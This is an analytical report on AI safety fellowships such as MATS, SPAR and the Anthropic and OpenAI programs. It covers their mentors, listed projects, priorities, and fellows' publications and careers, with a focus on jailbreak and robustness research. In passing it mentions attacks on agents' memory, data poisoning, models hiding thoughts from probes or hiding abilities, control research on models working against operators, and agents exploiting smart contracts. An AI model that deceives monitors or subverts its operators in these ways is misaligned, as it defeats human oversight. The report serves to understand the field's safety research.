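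Fellows working on control could design procedures for supervising an untrustworthy model, attack those procedures, and estimate how they would perform in a realistic deployment. Fellows working on alignment could improve Petri and Bloom, two automated auditing tools, so that the tests look more realistic and measure how inclined a model is to misbehave. A fellow could therefore spend the whole program on a red team without writing a jailbreak.

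All six mentors in the institute's stream list adversarial robustness among their interests. Alexandra Souly worked on StrongReject, the judge that the fellows used in their jailbreak tests, and on a benchmark for harmful behavior by agents. Asa Cooper Stickland was a MATS participant and later advised the fellows on targeted latent adversarial training while he was at New York University.

Milad Nasr's stream has a narrower subject. Nasr is a research scientist at OpenAI who co-wrote *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* with Nicholas Carlini. The MATS page *Milad Nasr* describes projects to understand models' dangerous capabilities, especially in security, and to find better ways to evaluate safety and robustness. A capability test measures how much harm a model could do if it complied fully, for example by finding flaws in software, while a robustness test measures how hard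 it is to make a model comply when it should refuse. Weak safeguards may leave a model fairly harmless if it can't do anything dangerous, but if it can, it may be a serious risk even with strong safeguards, because rare failures would do a lot of damage.

MATS's descriptions of these two streams list what fellows could work on, which is good evidence of what the mentors wanted. They are weak evidence of what the fellows did, because they don't cover what the fellows later published.

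### Robustness projects in SPAR

SPAR's clearest robustness result is still the refusal-direction paper, which began there. SPAR's *Research Projects* lists the 137 projects that mentors offered in spring 2026. Excluding borderline cases, eight (about 6 percent) are directly about attacking or defending models. The listed projects are plans, and they may change or fail once a team starts on them.

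Two proposals concern AI agents. Yiyou Sun and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a system in which AI agents test the security of other agents by organizing different kinds of attack on them. Ivaxi Sheth of the CISPA research center in Germany and Vyas Raina of Cambridge proposed studying attacks that lie dormant in an agent's memory and affect its behavior later, possibly during an unrelated task.

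Other projects are about detection. Andrew Draganov of LASR Labs asked whether poisoned training data leaves consistent signs inside a model. Linh Le and David Williams-King, from the Canadian institute Mila and the ERA fellowship, wanted to catch users who split a harmful hacking task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several sessions. The UK AI Security Institute had suggested a similar subject to MATS fellows, so newcomers could study much the same question through either program.

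On the training side, Tony Wang, who led the narrow-domain defense, offered a project on a 2018 challenge in which the attacker can use any input, not only slight changes to an existing one. David Demitri Africa of the UK AI Security Institute proposed making models more consistent in which parts of their input they attend to, hoping to reduce both jailbreaks and flattery.

The remaining two mentors, Pascal Berrang and Luca Arnaboldi of the University of Birmingham, work on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a certain property. Their background led them to ask whether such proofs could establish key safety properties of classifiers like Anthropic's. Anthropic had relied on people trying to break its classifiers, which can reveal a weakness but can't show that none remains. A proof could show this for the property it covers, but someone would first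 have to define that property precisely, and "never lets a bioweapon recipe through" is hard to express mathematically.

Emil Ryd and Keshav Shenoy, who listed the University of Oxford and Anthropic's fellowship as affiliations, proposed using jailbreaks as a safety tool that defenders would want to keep working. They suggested that people may one day need to audit AI systems more capable than themselves, and that attacks on the weaknesses of today's model designs could help auditors uncover what a system would otherwise hide.

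Some mentors were former fellows. Arditi offered a project in which one model learns to find strange behavior in another, perhaps guided by the second model's activations, so he was still using a model's internals to study how it goes wrong. Abhay Sheshadri, from the latent adversarial training team, offered a project on auditing models for hidden misbehavior instead of his earlier topic, jailbreak resistance.

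The table compares the questions. For projects that mentors had only proposed, it gives the output they planned or that the project implies.

| Mentor's background | Question | Kind of output | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (Panickssery, then Nanda) | How does a model represent refusal? | Paper and code | SPAR, then MATS |
| University research on robust training (Casper and Hadfield-Menell, MIT) | Can training against internal disturbances remove harmful behavior? | Paper, code, trained models and a public demonstration | MATS, with one core contributor from Astra |
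| Government testing (UK AI Security Institute) | Do safeguards, monitors and control measures hold up under attack? | Proposed: attack tools, test environments and benchmarks | MATS |
| Security research at a developer (Nasr, OpenAI) | What dangerous things can a model do, and how should researchers measure its robustness? | Proposed: evaluations | MATS |
| University security research (Sun and Song, Berkeley) | How can automated attacks test the security of AI agents? | Proposed: a testing framework | SPAR |
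| Research institute and fellowship (Le and Williams-King, Mila and ERA) | How can a developer detect misuse spread over several sessions? | Proposed: a detection system | SPAR |
| Formal verification (Berrang and Arnaboldi, Birmingham) | Can anyone prove that a classifier is safe? | Proposed: machine-checkable guarantees | SPAR |
| Former or current fellows (Ryd and Shenoy) | Can jailbreaks help auditors examine advanced AI? | Proposed: new attacks and a study of their usefulness | SPAR |

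## How the programs' stated priorities changed

MATS, Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a list of subjects they want fellows to study. All of their 2026 lists include robustness, usually within a broader category that the programs define differently.

| Program and date | Areas or tracks | Place of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2024–25 | Oversight and control; evaluations; interpretability; governance and strategy; AI agency | No track of its own |
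| MATS, autumn 2026 and winter 2027 | Empirical; theory; strategy and forecasting; policy and governance; systems security; biosecurity; founding and field-building | One of six subjects under the empirical track |
| Anthropic, 2024 announcement | Adversarial robustness, dangerous capability evaluations and scalable oversight, given as examples | First of three examples |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | AI safety; AI security; machine-learning systems and performance; reinforcement learning; economics and policy | Robustness under safety, red teaming under security |
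| Anthropic, January 2027 cohort | Scalable oversight; adversarial robustness and AI control; model organisms; mechanistic interpretability; AI security; model welfare | Shares an area with AI control |
| OpenAI, 2026–27 cohort | Safety evaluation; ethics; robustness; scalable mitigations; privacy-preserving safety methods; agentic oversight; high-severity misuse | One of seven areas |

### Interpretability's share of MATS

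In summer 2023, about a fifth of final projects at MATS involved mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, and about a third involved evaluations or demonstrations. In the next cohort, winter 2023–24, 52 percent of final presentations featured interpretability research, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. Some of the rise may be because the winter figure covers interpretability in general, while the summer figure covers only mechanistic work.

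Neel Nanda's large stream can't explain the winter figure by itself. He mentored 10 of the 63 fellows, so if each fellow gave one presentation, his stream accounted for at most 16 of the 52 percentage points, and fellows with other mentors gave most of the interpretability presentations.

By winter 2024–25, after MATS had set out to reduce interpretability's share, 18 of its 77 fellows (23 percent) were in the interpretability track. Some of this apparently large fall could come from a change in counting, because the earlier figure counted presentations that featured interpretability, while the track figure puts each fellow in one category. A presentation can feature interpretability and still be about something else. For example, the study that found a refusal direction inside chat models is both interpretability research and a study of how jailbreaks work.

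In November 2024, the MATS website still had a separate page for interpretability, *AI Interpretability*. Its mentors included Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI, who worked on detecting planning inside neural networks. FAR.AI also does robustness research, so a mentor's affiliation with an organization in that field didn't necessarily mean the mentor offered a robustness project.

A reader commenting on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* argued that people in AI safety had come to see policy and technical governance as more important, citing the founding of the UK AI Security Institute as one sign. The reader thought MATS was perhaps following this trend more slowly than one might expect, and worried that its fellows would then disproportionately want to join "scaling labs", the companies that train the largest models. Robustness would not have gained from the shift toward governance that this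 reader wanted, because it is technical work that those companies hire for.

MATS has since broadened in roughly that direction. For winter 2027, its *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 11 streams under policy and governance alone, with strategy and forecasting as a separate track. In winter 2024–25, the combined track had only six mentors. Interpretability no longer has its own track and is now part of the empirical track, alongside robustness and red teaming.

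MATS's track list no longer gives the number of interpretability fellows, so it is hard to tell whether the program met its goal. The meaning of "interpretability" has also changed. Nanda now describes his approach to MATS applicants as pragmatic. He looks for the problems that stand between current safety methods and the ones people will need, and he accepts simple techniques, such as reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A project from his stream might therefore not involve the inside of a model.

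### Where jailbreak work now sits at MATS

Jailbreak research belongs in MATS's empirical track, which is the largest. MATS defines this track by its method, which is running experiments on real models, and leaves the agenda open. Of the 56 streams on the winter 2027 page, 34 are listed under this track, and 13 of those are also listed under another. No stream has "robustness" or "jailbreak" in its name, but most are named after a mentor or an organization, so the names aren't strong evidence of what the streams study. One stream belongs to Maksym Andriushchenko, a co-author of the public benchmark JailbreakBench.

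MATS explicitly separates its systems security track from "AI security" in the sense of adversarial robustness or jailbreaking. Fellows in the track study how to protect data centers, chips and model weights. For example, fellows in one stream look for information that leaks from graphics processors, network switches, power supplies and cooling equipment. The two subjects are connected because someone who steals a model's weights can remove its refusals by fine-tuning, without needing a jailbreak.

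The separation affects who can do jailbreak research. For systems security, MATS wants people with deep expertise in areas such as cryptography, operating systems or vulnerability research, and doesn't require machine-learning experience. For the empirical track, it wants people who can design and run experiments on models. A professional hacker who wants to work on jailbreaks therefore competes mainly with machine-learning engineers.

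MATS doesn't strictly separate its empirical and systems security tracks. The mentor who wants fellows to hack real AI deployments offers that work in both. The same mentor also offers projects on benchmarks in the empirical track, and in systems security, projects on verification, which means checking that a computer ran the computation its operator claims.

Red teaming at MATS now covers much besides jailbreaks. Fellows in one empirical stream can attack methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning, and those in the biosecurity track can test biological AI models for dangerous capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's earlier stream put jailbreaks under misuse. For winter 2027, MATS lists streams called UK AISI Control and UK AISI Alignment Red Team, and neither name refers to misuse. The institute's mentors may still supervise jailbreak projects, but applicants would have to read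 the full descriptions to find out.

### Anthropic: robustness, control and security

The opening of Anthropic's 2024 announcement listed three example areas, starting with adversarial robustness. Its call for the January 2027 cohort listed six, one of which covered both robustness and AI control.

The pairing of robustness with control research is older than the 2026 list, though it looks like a demotion for robustness. In the footnotes to its 2024 announcement, Anthropic had already put *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* and the study of untrusted models beside its jailbreak papers. Researchers in both fields build monitors, attack them and measure how often something harmful gets through. The adversary in robustness research is a person who chooses inputs to make a model fail, while in control research it is the model itself, which may be trying to get around its operators.

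Still, because control and jailbreaks share a heading, the stated priority is less informative about jailbreak research. All the projects Anthropic's mentors supervise in this area could be about control, and the list would look the same.

Anthropic also set up separate safety and security tracks in 2026. According to a Business Today report that May, the safety track included adversarial robustness, scalable oversight (how people can supervise AI on work that is hard for them to check), mechanistic interpretability and AI welfare. The security track covered offensive security research, red teaming, finding vulnerabilities and cyber risks from AI. "Red teaming" could mean attacks on AI models or on ordinary computer systems, and it is unclear from the report which was meant. An applicant interested in jailbreaks might therefore have reason to choose either track.

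Anthropic's main example of security research is a project on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and transfer money automatically. A flaw in one can let a thief take the money. Fellows developed AI agents that identified vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million. The agents also discovered two zero-days, which are flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them. Anthropic mentions these two separately, which suggests that the $4.6 million came at least mostly from flaws people had already found. Anthropic concluded that it is now technically possible for AI agents to exploit software at a profit without human direction.

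Unlike jailbreak research, which treats the model as the target, this project has the model do the attacking. The fellows could find out how much money an agent might steal without measuring how easily a criminal could get a commercial model to help. But that amount affects how much jailbreaks matter, because refusal training and classifiers may be all that stops a criminal from using a model with these skills through an API.

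Anthropic puts defense against jailbreaks under the same security heading. It describes the fellows' security work as studying how language models could automate attacks that now require skilled people and finding ways to respond quickly to new jailbreaks. Jailbreak research could therefore fall under either robustness and control or security in the 2027 call. MATS puts security and jailbreaks in separate tracks.

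The only jailbreak project among the examples on Anthropic's page is rapid response, which Alwin Peng began at MATS before Anthropic's formal fellowship existed. The list is incomplete, since Anthropic calls these "a few examples" and refers readers to its blog for the rest. Its fellows were still doing robustness research in 2026, when they worked on automated red teaming.

### OpenAI's first list

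OpenAI has published only one list of priority areas for its fellowship, so it's too early to see a change. The list is for the cohort that runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027. Robustness is one of the seven areas listed, and OpenAI says there are others.

Three of the seven priorities could cover a jailbreak project. A fellow who develops a classifier that needs little compute could present it as robustness or as a scalable mitigation. A fellow who tests whether a chatbot's safeguards hold up against requests about biological weapons could apply under robustness or high-severity misuse. But OpenAI doesn't specify *adversarial* robustness, so a robustness project might not involve jailbreaks at all. For example, a fellow might study how a model handles unusual inputs that nobody chose in order to make it fail.

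OpenAI wrote the announcement before selecting any fellows, so it doesn't include their names or research topics. Until the fellows' papers, benchmarks and datasets appear, the list of priorities is evidence of what OpenAI was willing to support in April 2026, not of how many fellows took up robustness.

### From a list to the work done

Published priorities show applicants which proposals a program will consider and, like the choice of mentors, probably affect who applies. But none of the lists gives the number of slots for each area, and a program can accept one fellow or twenty in an area it lists as a priority.

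Short lists can also leave out subjects that mentors supervise. MATS's autumn 2026 summary of the Anthropic stream lists control, scalable oversight, model organisms, model internals, model welfare and security, "and more". It omits robustness, which is one of the five research areas in MATS's fuller description of the stream. Someone who read only the summary could wrongly conclude that the stream excluded jailbreak research.

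Stated priorities may also follow research already under way instead of directing new work. Anthropic illustrated its 2024 research areas with existing papers, so the areas partly described what its mentors were doing before the fellowship existed. At MATS, interpretability grew to half of the presentations, and the organizers then set a goal of reducing that share. The goal is good evidence that they thought the cohort was unbalanced, but it doesn't show that later fellows chose different questions because of it.

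A better test would compare the number of projects in each area before and after a program changed its priorities. MATS's figures for interpretability come closest to this, but MATS changed how it counted when it changed its tracks.

### Counting the projects on offer

Project lists are more specific than priority lists, because a mentor has to propose a question and offer time to supervise it. Pranjal Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) is a study of what the field was training newcomers to do, based on project lists. Garg, who had been applying for short research jobs in AI safety, collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and assigned research themes to each. In his view, each fellowship project is a bet on a line of research, and the lists together show which lines the field is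 betting on.

The method has weaknesses as a measure of robustness work. Garg assigned the themes himself, and someone else might have classified the same projects differently. Entries from different programs aren't equivalent, because a MATS stream can contain several projects by several fellows, while an entry on SPAR's list is a single project. The four programs don't include the fellowships run by Anthropic and OpenAI, although Anthropic's mentors appear through MATS. The method also counts projects offered, some of which may never be finished.

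SPAR gives each of the 137 projects on its spring 2026 list one or more subject labels. There is no "robustness" label, and the closest is "AI security", so the number of robustness projects depends heavily on which labels are counted. The table compares several ways of counting. The labels are SPAR's own, and the robustness projects were judged from their descriptions.

| What counts | Projects | Share of 137 |
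|---|---|---|
| Label "AI security" | 19 | 13.9% |
| Directly about attacking or defending models | 8 | 5.8% |
| The same, plus three borderline projects | 11 | 8.0% |
| Label "mechanistic interpretability" | 19 | 13.9% |
| Either of two interpretability labels | 25 | 18.2% |

SPAR labels 19 projects as AI security, the same number as mechanistic interpretability. But only six of the AI security projects are about attacking or defending models. Most of the other 13 concern chips, data centers, model weights or ways to verify what a computer has run, and one is about a proposed legal right to protect people's AI agents from tampering. Two of the eight robustness projects have other labels. The proposal to train models to attend to their input more consistently is listed under alignment. The attempt to prove safety properties of classifiers is listed under AI control and scalable oversight.

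Three projects are harder to classify because they involve something like an attack but mainly study misalignment rather than misuse. One examines whether models could hide their thoughts from probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's activations. Another examines whether a classifier could become misaligned from reading the harmful prompts it is supposed to screen. The third, by Andy Arditi, trains one model to find strange behavior in another.

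The interpretability count has similar problems. Two of the six projects labeled "developmental interpretability" are about making a model's outputs reproducible so that outsiders can verify them. One project, on whether data poisoning leaves recognizable signs inside a model, is labeled both security and mechanistic interpretability, so the shares in the table can't be added together.

Interpretability leads robustness in every comparison except the one that counts all AI security projects as robustness. Under the stricter definition, more than twice as many projects are on mechanistic interpretability as on robustness.

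Errors by a single labeler would affect the smaller category more. Let p be the true share of projects on a subject, s the fraction of those projects that the labeler recognizes, and f the fraction of all other projects that the labeler wrongly includes. The share that the labeler reports is then

p × s + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose someone labeling projects by topic recognizes seven out of eight relevant projects and wrongly includes 5 percent of the rest. These error rates are invented, but they would be respectable for a person reading hundreds of short descriptions. In SPAR's list, the labeler would miss one real robustness project and add six or seven false ones, which would raise robustness's measured share by two-thirds, from 5.8 to about 9.8 percent. Mechanistic interpretability's share would rise only from 13.9 to about 16.4 percent, so the gap between the two would shrink from about 8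 percentage points to less than 7.

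## What fellows published and where they went to work

When Anthropic announced its fellowship in 2024, it wanted every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a research paper. It has since reported the fellows' publication rate at least four times, but the group it counted kept changing.

| Date | Group counted | Share who published | Share who joined Anthropic full-time |
|---|---|---|---|
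| December 2025 | First cohort | 80%, academic papers | 40% |
| January 2026 | "Previous cohorts" | Over 80%, papers | — |
| Mid-2026 | One earlier cohort | Over 80%, papers | — |
| Call for January 2027 | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 | Over 65%, published work | Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts |

The December 2025 figures come from an Anthropic post that Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025) summarized. The January wording comes from an Anthropic job post, and the mid-2026 wording comes from the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*.

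Both rates are lower in the latest call, but the first cohort was too small to show that later fellows did worse. Anthropic had planned for 10 to 15 fellows. If 12 took part, about 10 published and 5 got jobs, and one more or one fewer would have moved either rate by eight percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying publication rate would then run from about 55 to 95 percent, which includes the later rate of 65 percent.

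Recent fellows have also had less time to publish, and some of the 200 may still have been in the program. If 38 of them were too new to have published, a rate of about 80 percent among the other 162 would bring the overall figure to 65 percent. Anthropic doesn't give the number of recent fellows, so this shows only that the rate could have stayed the same.

The rates also differ in what they count. The earlier ones counted papers, while the latest counts published work, which could include a blog post or a tool. If Anthropic still counted only papers, the latest rate might be lower than 65 percent, which would make any real fall larger than it appears.

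The hiring rate fell less, and the number of hires grew a great deal. If past cohorts had 150 fellows, 35 percent would be more than 50 people, compared with about five from the first cohort. The rate covers only fellows who joined Anthropic to work on safety. Anthropic says it has helped many more work on safety elsewhere but gives no number. It doesn't break either rate down by subject, so outsiders can't tell whether fellows who studied jailbreaks were more likely to be hired there than those who studied interpretability.

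### MATS's papers and alumni

By September 2026, MATS credited its 631 participants with more than 220 papers, over 19,000 citations and an h-index of 59, meaning 59 of the papers had at least 59 citations each. That is roughly one paper for every three participants, but many papers have several fellows as authors. In its call for the winter 2026 cohort, MATS had counted more than 115 papers and 5,200 citations. Citations have grown much faster than papers since that call, probably in part because older papers keep collecting them.

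Both MATS and Anthropic list the rapid response project and the smart-contract study. An earlier version of the MATS home page described the smart-contract study as "a recent MATS and Anthropic Fellows project".

The table, from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, shows how many fellows in each cohort have at least one publication in MATS's alumni tracker. MATS counts each person once, under the latest phase they joined.

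| Cohort | Published, main program only | Published, extension phase |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| Winter 2026 | 12 of 87 (14%) | — |

Of 382 fellows, 215 (56 percent) had published. The share is 69 percent without the winter 2026 cohort, whose fellows had only about six months to publish. This is close to Anthropic's 65 percent, though the two organizations may count publications differently. Fellows who extended published more often in every cohort, but part of the difference may come from how MATS selected them.

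MATS's employment figures are harder to check. On its home page, MATS reports that 75 percent of alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but not how many alumni it asked or how many answered. The previous figure was 80 percent, and in its calls for the winter 2026 and autumn 2026 cohorts, MATS applied it only to alumni who had finished before 2025. The 75 percent figure has no such limit, so it may include people who finished recently and haven't had time to find a job.

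MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 got 123 responses, roughly a quarter of the program's about 450 participants by then. Alumni chose whether to take part, and MATS warns that engaged and successful people are overrepresented. It treats the results as an upper bound on the program's effect.

The survey's job data look wrong even as an upper bound. The breakdown by cohort covers 106 respondents and implies that about 86 of them, or 81 percent, worked at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. Those 86 include all 18 respondents from the summer 2025 extension phase, although they had barely finished the main program when MATS sent out the survey. MATS doesn't explain the category, which may include people with a mentor or collaborator at a company.

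The survey is more useful on what alumni thought they had gained. Thirty-two credited MATS with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. According to the accompanying commentary, alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials. But skills were the most common single answer, so this is true only if the résumé, connection and reference answers are added together.

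### How hard it was to get a job

Mentors in the winter 2023–24 cohort judged that 77 percent of the 56 fellows they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference, and that 41 percent could get an offer from a safety team at an AI company, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. Most of the fellows who went on to that cohort's extension phase wanted to join a frontier lab, but five months after it ended, MATS had found no clear case of anyone with that plan who had succeeded.

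Of the fellows counted, 61 percent were working on AI safety full-time, often as independent researchers, and 22 percent were doing a PhD. One had co-founded a safety organization, Decode Research. Seventeen percent had no job yet. This could mean six people or three, because the percentages work out to whole numbers for both the full group of 36 and the 18 who answered a follow-up survey.

The mentors weren't necessarily wrong, since they were judging what fellows could achieve and five months is a short time. But there may also have been too few openings. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that extremely selective hiring was keeping promising candidates out of the field. It also thought AI automation was raising the hiring standard. This still seems to be a problem in 2026, since the new MATS Residency invites applications from,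 among others, alumni "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab".

### Moving from one program to another

Some fellows go on to another fellowship instead of a job. The broadest evidence comes from a dataset of 647 people who took part in at least one of nine programs. Its compiler went through LinkedIn profiles by hand to find people who listed one of the programs. MATS accounts for 218 people, GovAI, which trains researchers in AI governance, for 118, ERA for 84 and Pivotal for 67. The rest come from Talos Network, Apart Labs, PIBBS, the Tarbell journalism program and IAPS, which works on AI policy. The dataset leaves out Astra and the fellowships run by Anthropic and OpenAI.

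Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5 percent) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before the program that put them in the dataset and 72 had done one after it, so 13 had done both. Among people who did more than one fellowship, ERA often came early and MATS usually came later. Seventeen of ERA's 84 alumni went on to another program, and 8 had done one before. Thirty-three of MATS's 218 alumni had done another program first, and 15 did one afterward.

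There were 13 direct moves between MATS and SPAR, more than between MATS and any other program. There were nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, seven with ARENA (a training course in machine-learning engineering for safety research), and six with ERA. These counts include moves in both directions, but most were probably toward MATS, since many of its alumni had done another program first. Andy Arditi, for example, moved from SPAR to MATS and took the refusal-direction project with him.

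The compiler estimated that the dataset covers a third to a half of all alumni. It includes 218 MATS profiles, about half the 446 fellows that MATS reported in its call for summer 2026. People who left AI safety may be less likely to list a fellowship, which would make retention look too high. People who stayed may leave out a less selective program such as SPAR, which would make moves between programs look too rare.

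A quick analysis of the same people found about 80 percent still working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. The compiler used AI tools and personal judgment to decide who counted, and described the result as a rough indication. About 30 people (about 4.5 percent) worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Other alumni worked on those labs' safety teams, but the compiler gave no figure for them.

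### Five careers in attacks and safeguards

John Hughes was a machine-learning engineer at Speechmatics before he joined MATS in summer 2023 under Ethan Perez. His MATS paper on AI debate won a best-paper award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. According to MATS's *John Hughes*, he then worked for Anthropic as a contractor on the narrow-domain defense and the study of repeated jailbreak attempts. He is now on Anthropic's staff and studies AI control.

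Alwin Peng began the rapid-response project at MATS and later joined Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, which works on jailbreak robustness, automated red teaming and monitoring. Meg Tong is on the same team. MATS names her as the fellow on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which shows that chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear. She then became a lead researcher on Anthropic's first classifiers. The team had ten members when Anthropic introduced it, so at least a fifth were MATS alumni.

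Quentin Feuillade-Montixi had no academic background. After MATS, he worked as a contractor for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and evaluated GPT-4 before its release. He then co-founded PRISM Eval, where he built an automated red-teaming system that he presented at the Paris AI summit. He has since started another company, WeaveMind.

Dillon Bowen has a doctorate in decision processes and took part in MATS before becoming a research scientist at FAR.AI. His FAR.AI profile lists a study in which one team built models that hid their abilities and another tried to detect them. The profile describes his research there in the past tense, so he has probably left.

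Of the five, only Peng clearly worked on jailbreaks during his fellowship. Hughes and Tong worked on other subjects at MATS and took up safeguards while working with Perez and his colleagues. These careers are little evidence of how often fellows move into this research, because programs and employers profile people who stayed in the field. A fellow who studied jailbreaks for three months and then went back to ordinary software work wouldn't appear in these profiles.

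### When fellows become mentors

A fellow who does well leaves with a reference, collaborators and a line of research. Dan Valentine, a MATS alumnus who now works at Anthropic, said that Perez advised his fellows on direction, got them access to more models and money for computing, and introduced them to people who became collaborators. Once these fellows have research jobs, they are likely to have more ideas than time, and by mentoring they can pass some on to newcomers, who may later do the same.

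The clearest example is in refusal research and spans three generations of mentors. Evan Hubinger mentored Nina Panickssery at MATS, where she worked on steering Llama 2 by adding a direction to its activations. She then mentored Arditi in SPAR on the refusal-direction project, and Arditi later offered SPAR mentees a project of his own.

Marius Hobbhahn followed a similar path outside jailbreak research. He was a fellow under Hubinger in the winter of 2022–23, co-founded Apollo Research and returned to MATS as a mentor. One of his fellows, who worked with him on monitoring models from the outside, is now a research manager at MATS in London, so alumni can influence later fellows as staff as well as mentors.

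Teams can pass research questions to fellows in the same way. Anthropic said that its Safeguards Research Team would run some projects through MATS and work closely with the company's own fellowship. Peng is the last author on the smart-contract study by Anthropic and MATS fellows. The last author is often the senior researcher on a project, although MATS doesn't call Peng the mentor for this study.

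None of the programs seems to publish the share of its mentors who are former fellows. In the two MATS streams with the most mentors interested in robustness, at least 2 of the 17 mentors had been MATS fellows. They are Asa Cooper Stickland, one of six mentors in the UK AI Security Institute's red-team stream, and Sara Price, one of 11 in Anthropic's. The true number may be higher, because not every mentor's profile mentions a fellowship.

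A subject could keep going even if few fellows return as mentors. Suppose a mentor takes two fellows in each of four cohorts, all on jailbreaks. If one of the eight later mentors the same number of people on jailbreaks, the number of mentors stays the same, and if two do, it doubles. These numbers are invented and assume that alumni keep their old subject, but Peng, Arditi and Abhay Sheshadri have all since worked on or offered projects about something else.

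## How far mentors decided the questions

A mentor decides a fellow's subject only if the fellow would otherwise have studied something else. Some fellows who worked on jailbreaks under a mentor would have done so anyway, on their own or in another program, while others would have studied something different under a different mentor or done no research at all. A list of jailbreak papers can't show how many fellows are in each group, because it includes papers from both.

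Mentors can also determine how many newcomers study robustness without changing anyone's interests. Suppose 30 applicants want to study jailbreaks and the robustness mentors have 12 slots. Four more slots would put four more people on jailbreaks. If only eight applicants wanted the subject, extra slots would add nobody unless the mentors won over people with other interests. In practice, places seem scarcer than interest. MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026 from 2,210 completed applications.

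### Why mentors seem to matter most

MATS decides which research agendas have places before it admits anyone, which gives its mentors reason to pick people who will advance those agendas. One of its streams has 18 mentors from OpenAI. According to MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*, most fellows in that stream will work on something that fits a mentor's ongoing research, and concrete overlap with one or two mentors' interests matters more than broad interest. In MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, an interpretability mentor says he likes to be closely involved and finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast. A mentor like this can choose fellows for their speed and provide much of the direction himself.

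Fellows' papers also resemble their mentors' earlier ones. Stephen Casper's fellows developed a targeted version of a training method he had already published. Nina Panickssery had steered a model by adding a direction to its activations before she proposed that her mentees look for a refusal direction. Ethan Perez co-wrote early work on automated red teaming and contributed to four jailbreak studies with outside collaborators in 2024.

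A resemblance between fellows' projects and their mentors' papers does not by itself show that the mentors chose the questions, because people who already like a mentor's papers are more likely to apply to that mentor. Most of the fellows who worked on Casper's method had already discussed the subject with his team. Some fellows also had a large say in the questions. John Hughes wrote the initial proposal for the study of repeated jailbreak attempts, and MATS says fellows develop research directions with their mentors and become more independent as the program goes on.

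Counting mentors by their listed interests would overstate how much robustness supervision is available. Seventeen of the 18 OpenAI mentors list adversarial robustness, but all 17 list the same five interests in the same order. Only five of the 18 biographies mention attacks, robustness or red teaming.

### Applicants who already wanted the subject

Applicants choose where to apply, and MATS tells them to pick streams that match their research interests. Some have studied attacks before they get a fellowship mentor, as the blogger yeedrag had, according to *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025). If most robustness fellows were similar, mentors would mainly have given them money and advice for work they already wanted to do.

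However, which stream an applicant ranks first depends partly on what programs offer. Garg, who counted the projects on four programs' lists, describes applying as reading mentors' pages, one project after another, and treats each project as a view of a senior researcher's agenda. An applicant who spends weeks reading such pages, knowing that mentors look for overlap with their own work, has a strong incentive to develop matching interests.

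Demand can also change the supply of mentors. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, the interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in a 2024 paper that demand for advisors had pushed some academics who study language processing to take up mechanistic interpretability. "Students need advisors," they wrote, and "Funders need grant recipients." The same could have happened with jailbreaks, which quickly attracted university groups in 2023. A professor who took up jailbreaks because students kept asking about them, and then became a fellowship mentor, would look like the source of the students' interest.

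Student demand for jailbreak supervisors can't by itself create slots at MATS, though, because its staff and advisors decide who mentors. For winter 2024–25, MATS deliberately increased the shares of evaluations and of oversight and control, although more researchers wanted to mentor in interpretability than in any other track. Student demand probably affects which researchers want to mentor more than which of them get slots.

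### Popularity, publishing pressure and cheap access

Jailbreaks became a popular subject almost everywhere after ChatGPT's release, so newcomers might have taken them up whoever was mentoring. This is plausible, but there seems to be no published count of jailbreak papers by newcomers outside the programs, and the evidence from inside the programs gives it limited support. In winter 2023–24, after a year of excitement about jailbreaks, 37 percent of MATS fellows' talks featured mechanistic interpretability, and at least three of the 23 mentors had recently published on attacks or safeguards. If popularity in the wider field had set the subjects, the cohort should have leaned further toward jailbreaks. But people keen on jailbreaks may not have applied to AI safety programs.

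Pressure to publish is easier to document. At the end of the same cohort, over 60 percent of fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, more than named any other obstacle. An attack paper is a sensible response, because a fellow can get a first result in days, the measure of success is standard, and it is easy to explain to a reviewer that a well-known model fails. The number of fellows who named their publication record fell during the program, after rising during the previous one. MATS took this as a sign that fellows had concentrated on publishable projects instead of changing direction repeatedly. Anthropic's fellows had a similar incentive from the start, because Anthropic wanted a paper from each of them.

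The best-known robustness papers from these programs aren't quick attacks. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that image jailbreaks mostly failed to transfer, which is harder to publish than a success. The rapid-response and latent adversarial training projects developed defenses. Publishing pressure may affect the form of a project more than its subject, since an interpretability fellow under the same pressure would look for a quick interpretability result. The pressure may even work through the mentors, who know which of their ideas a newcomer could finish.

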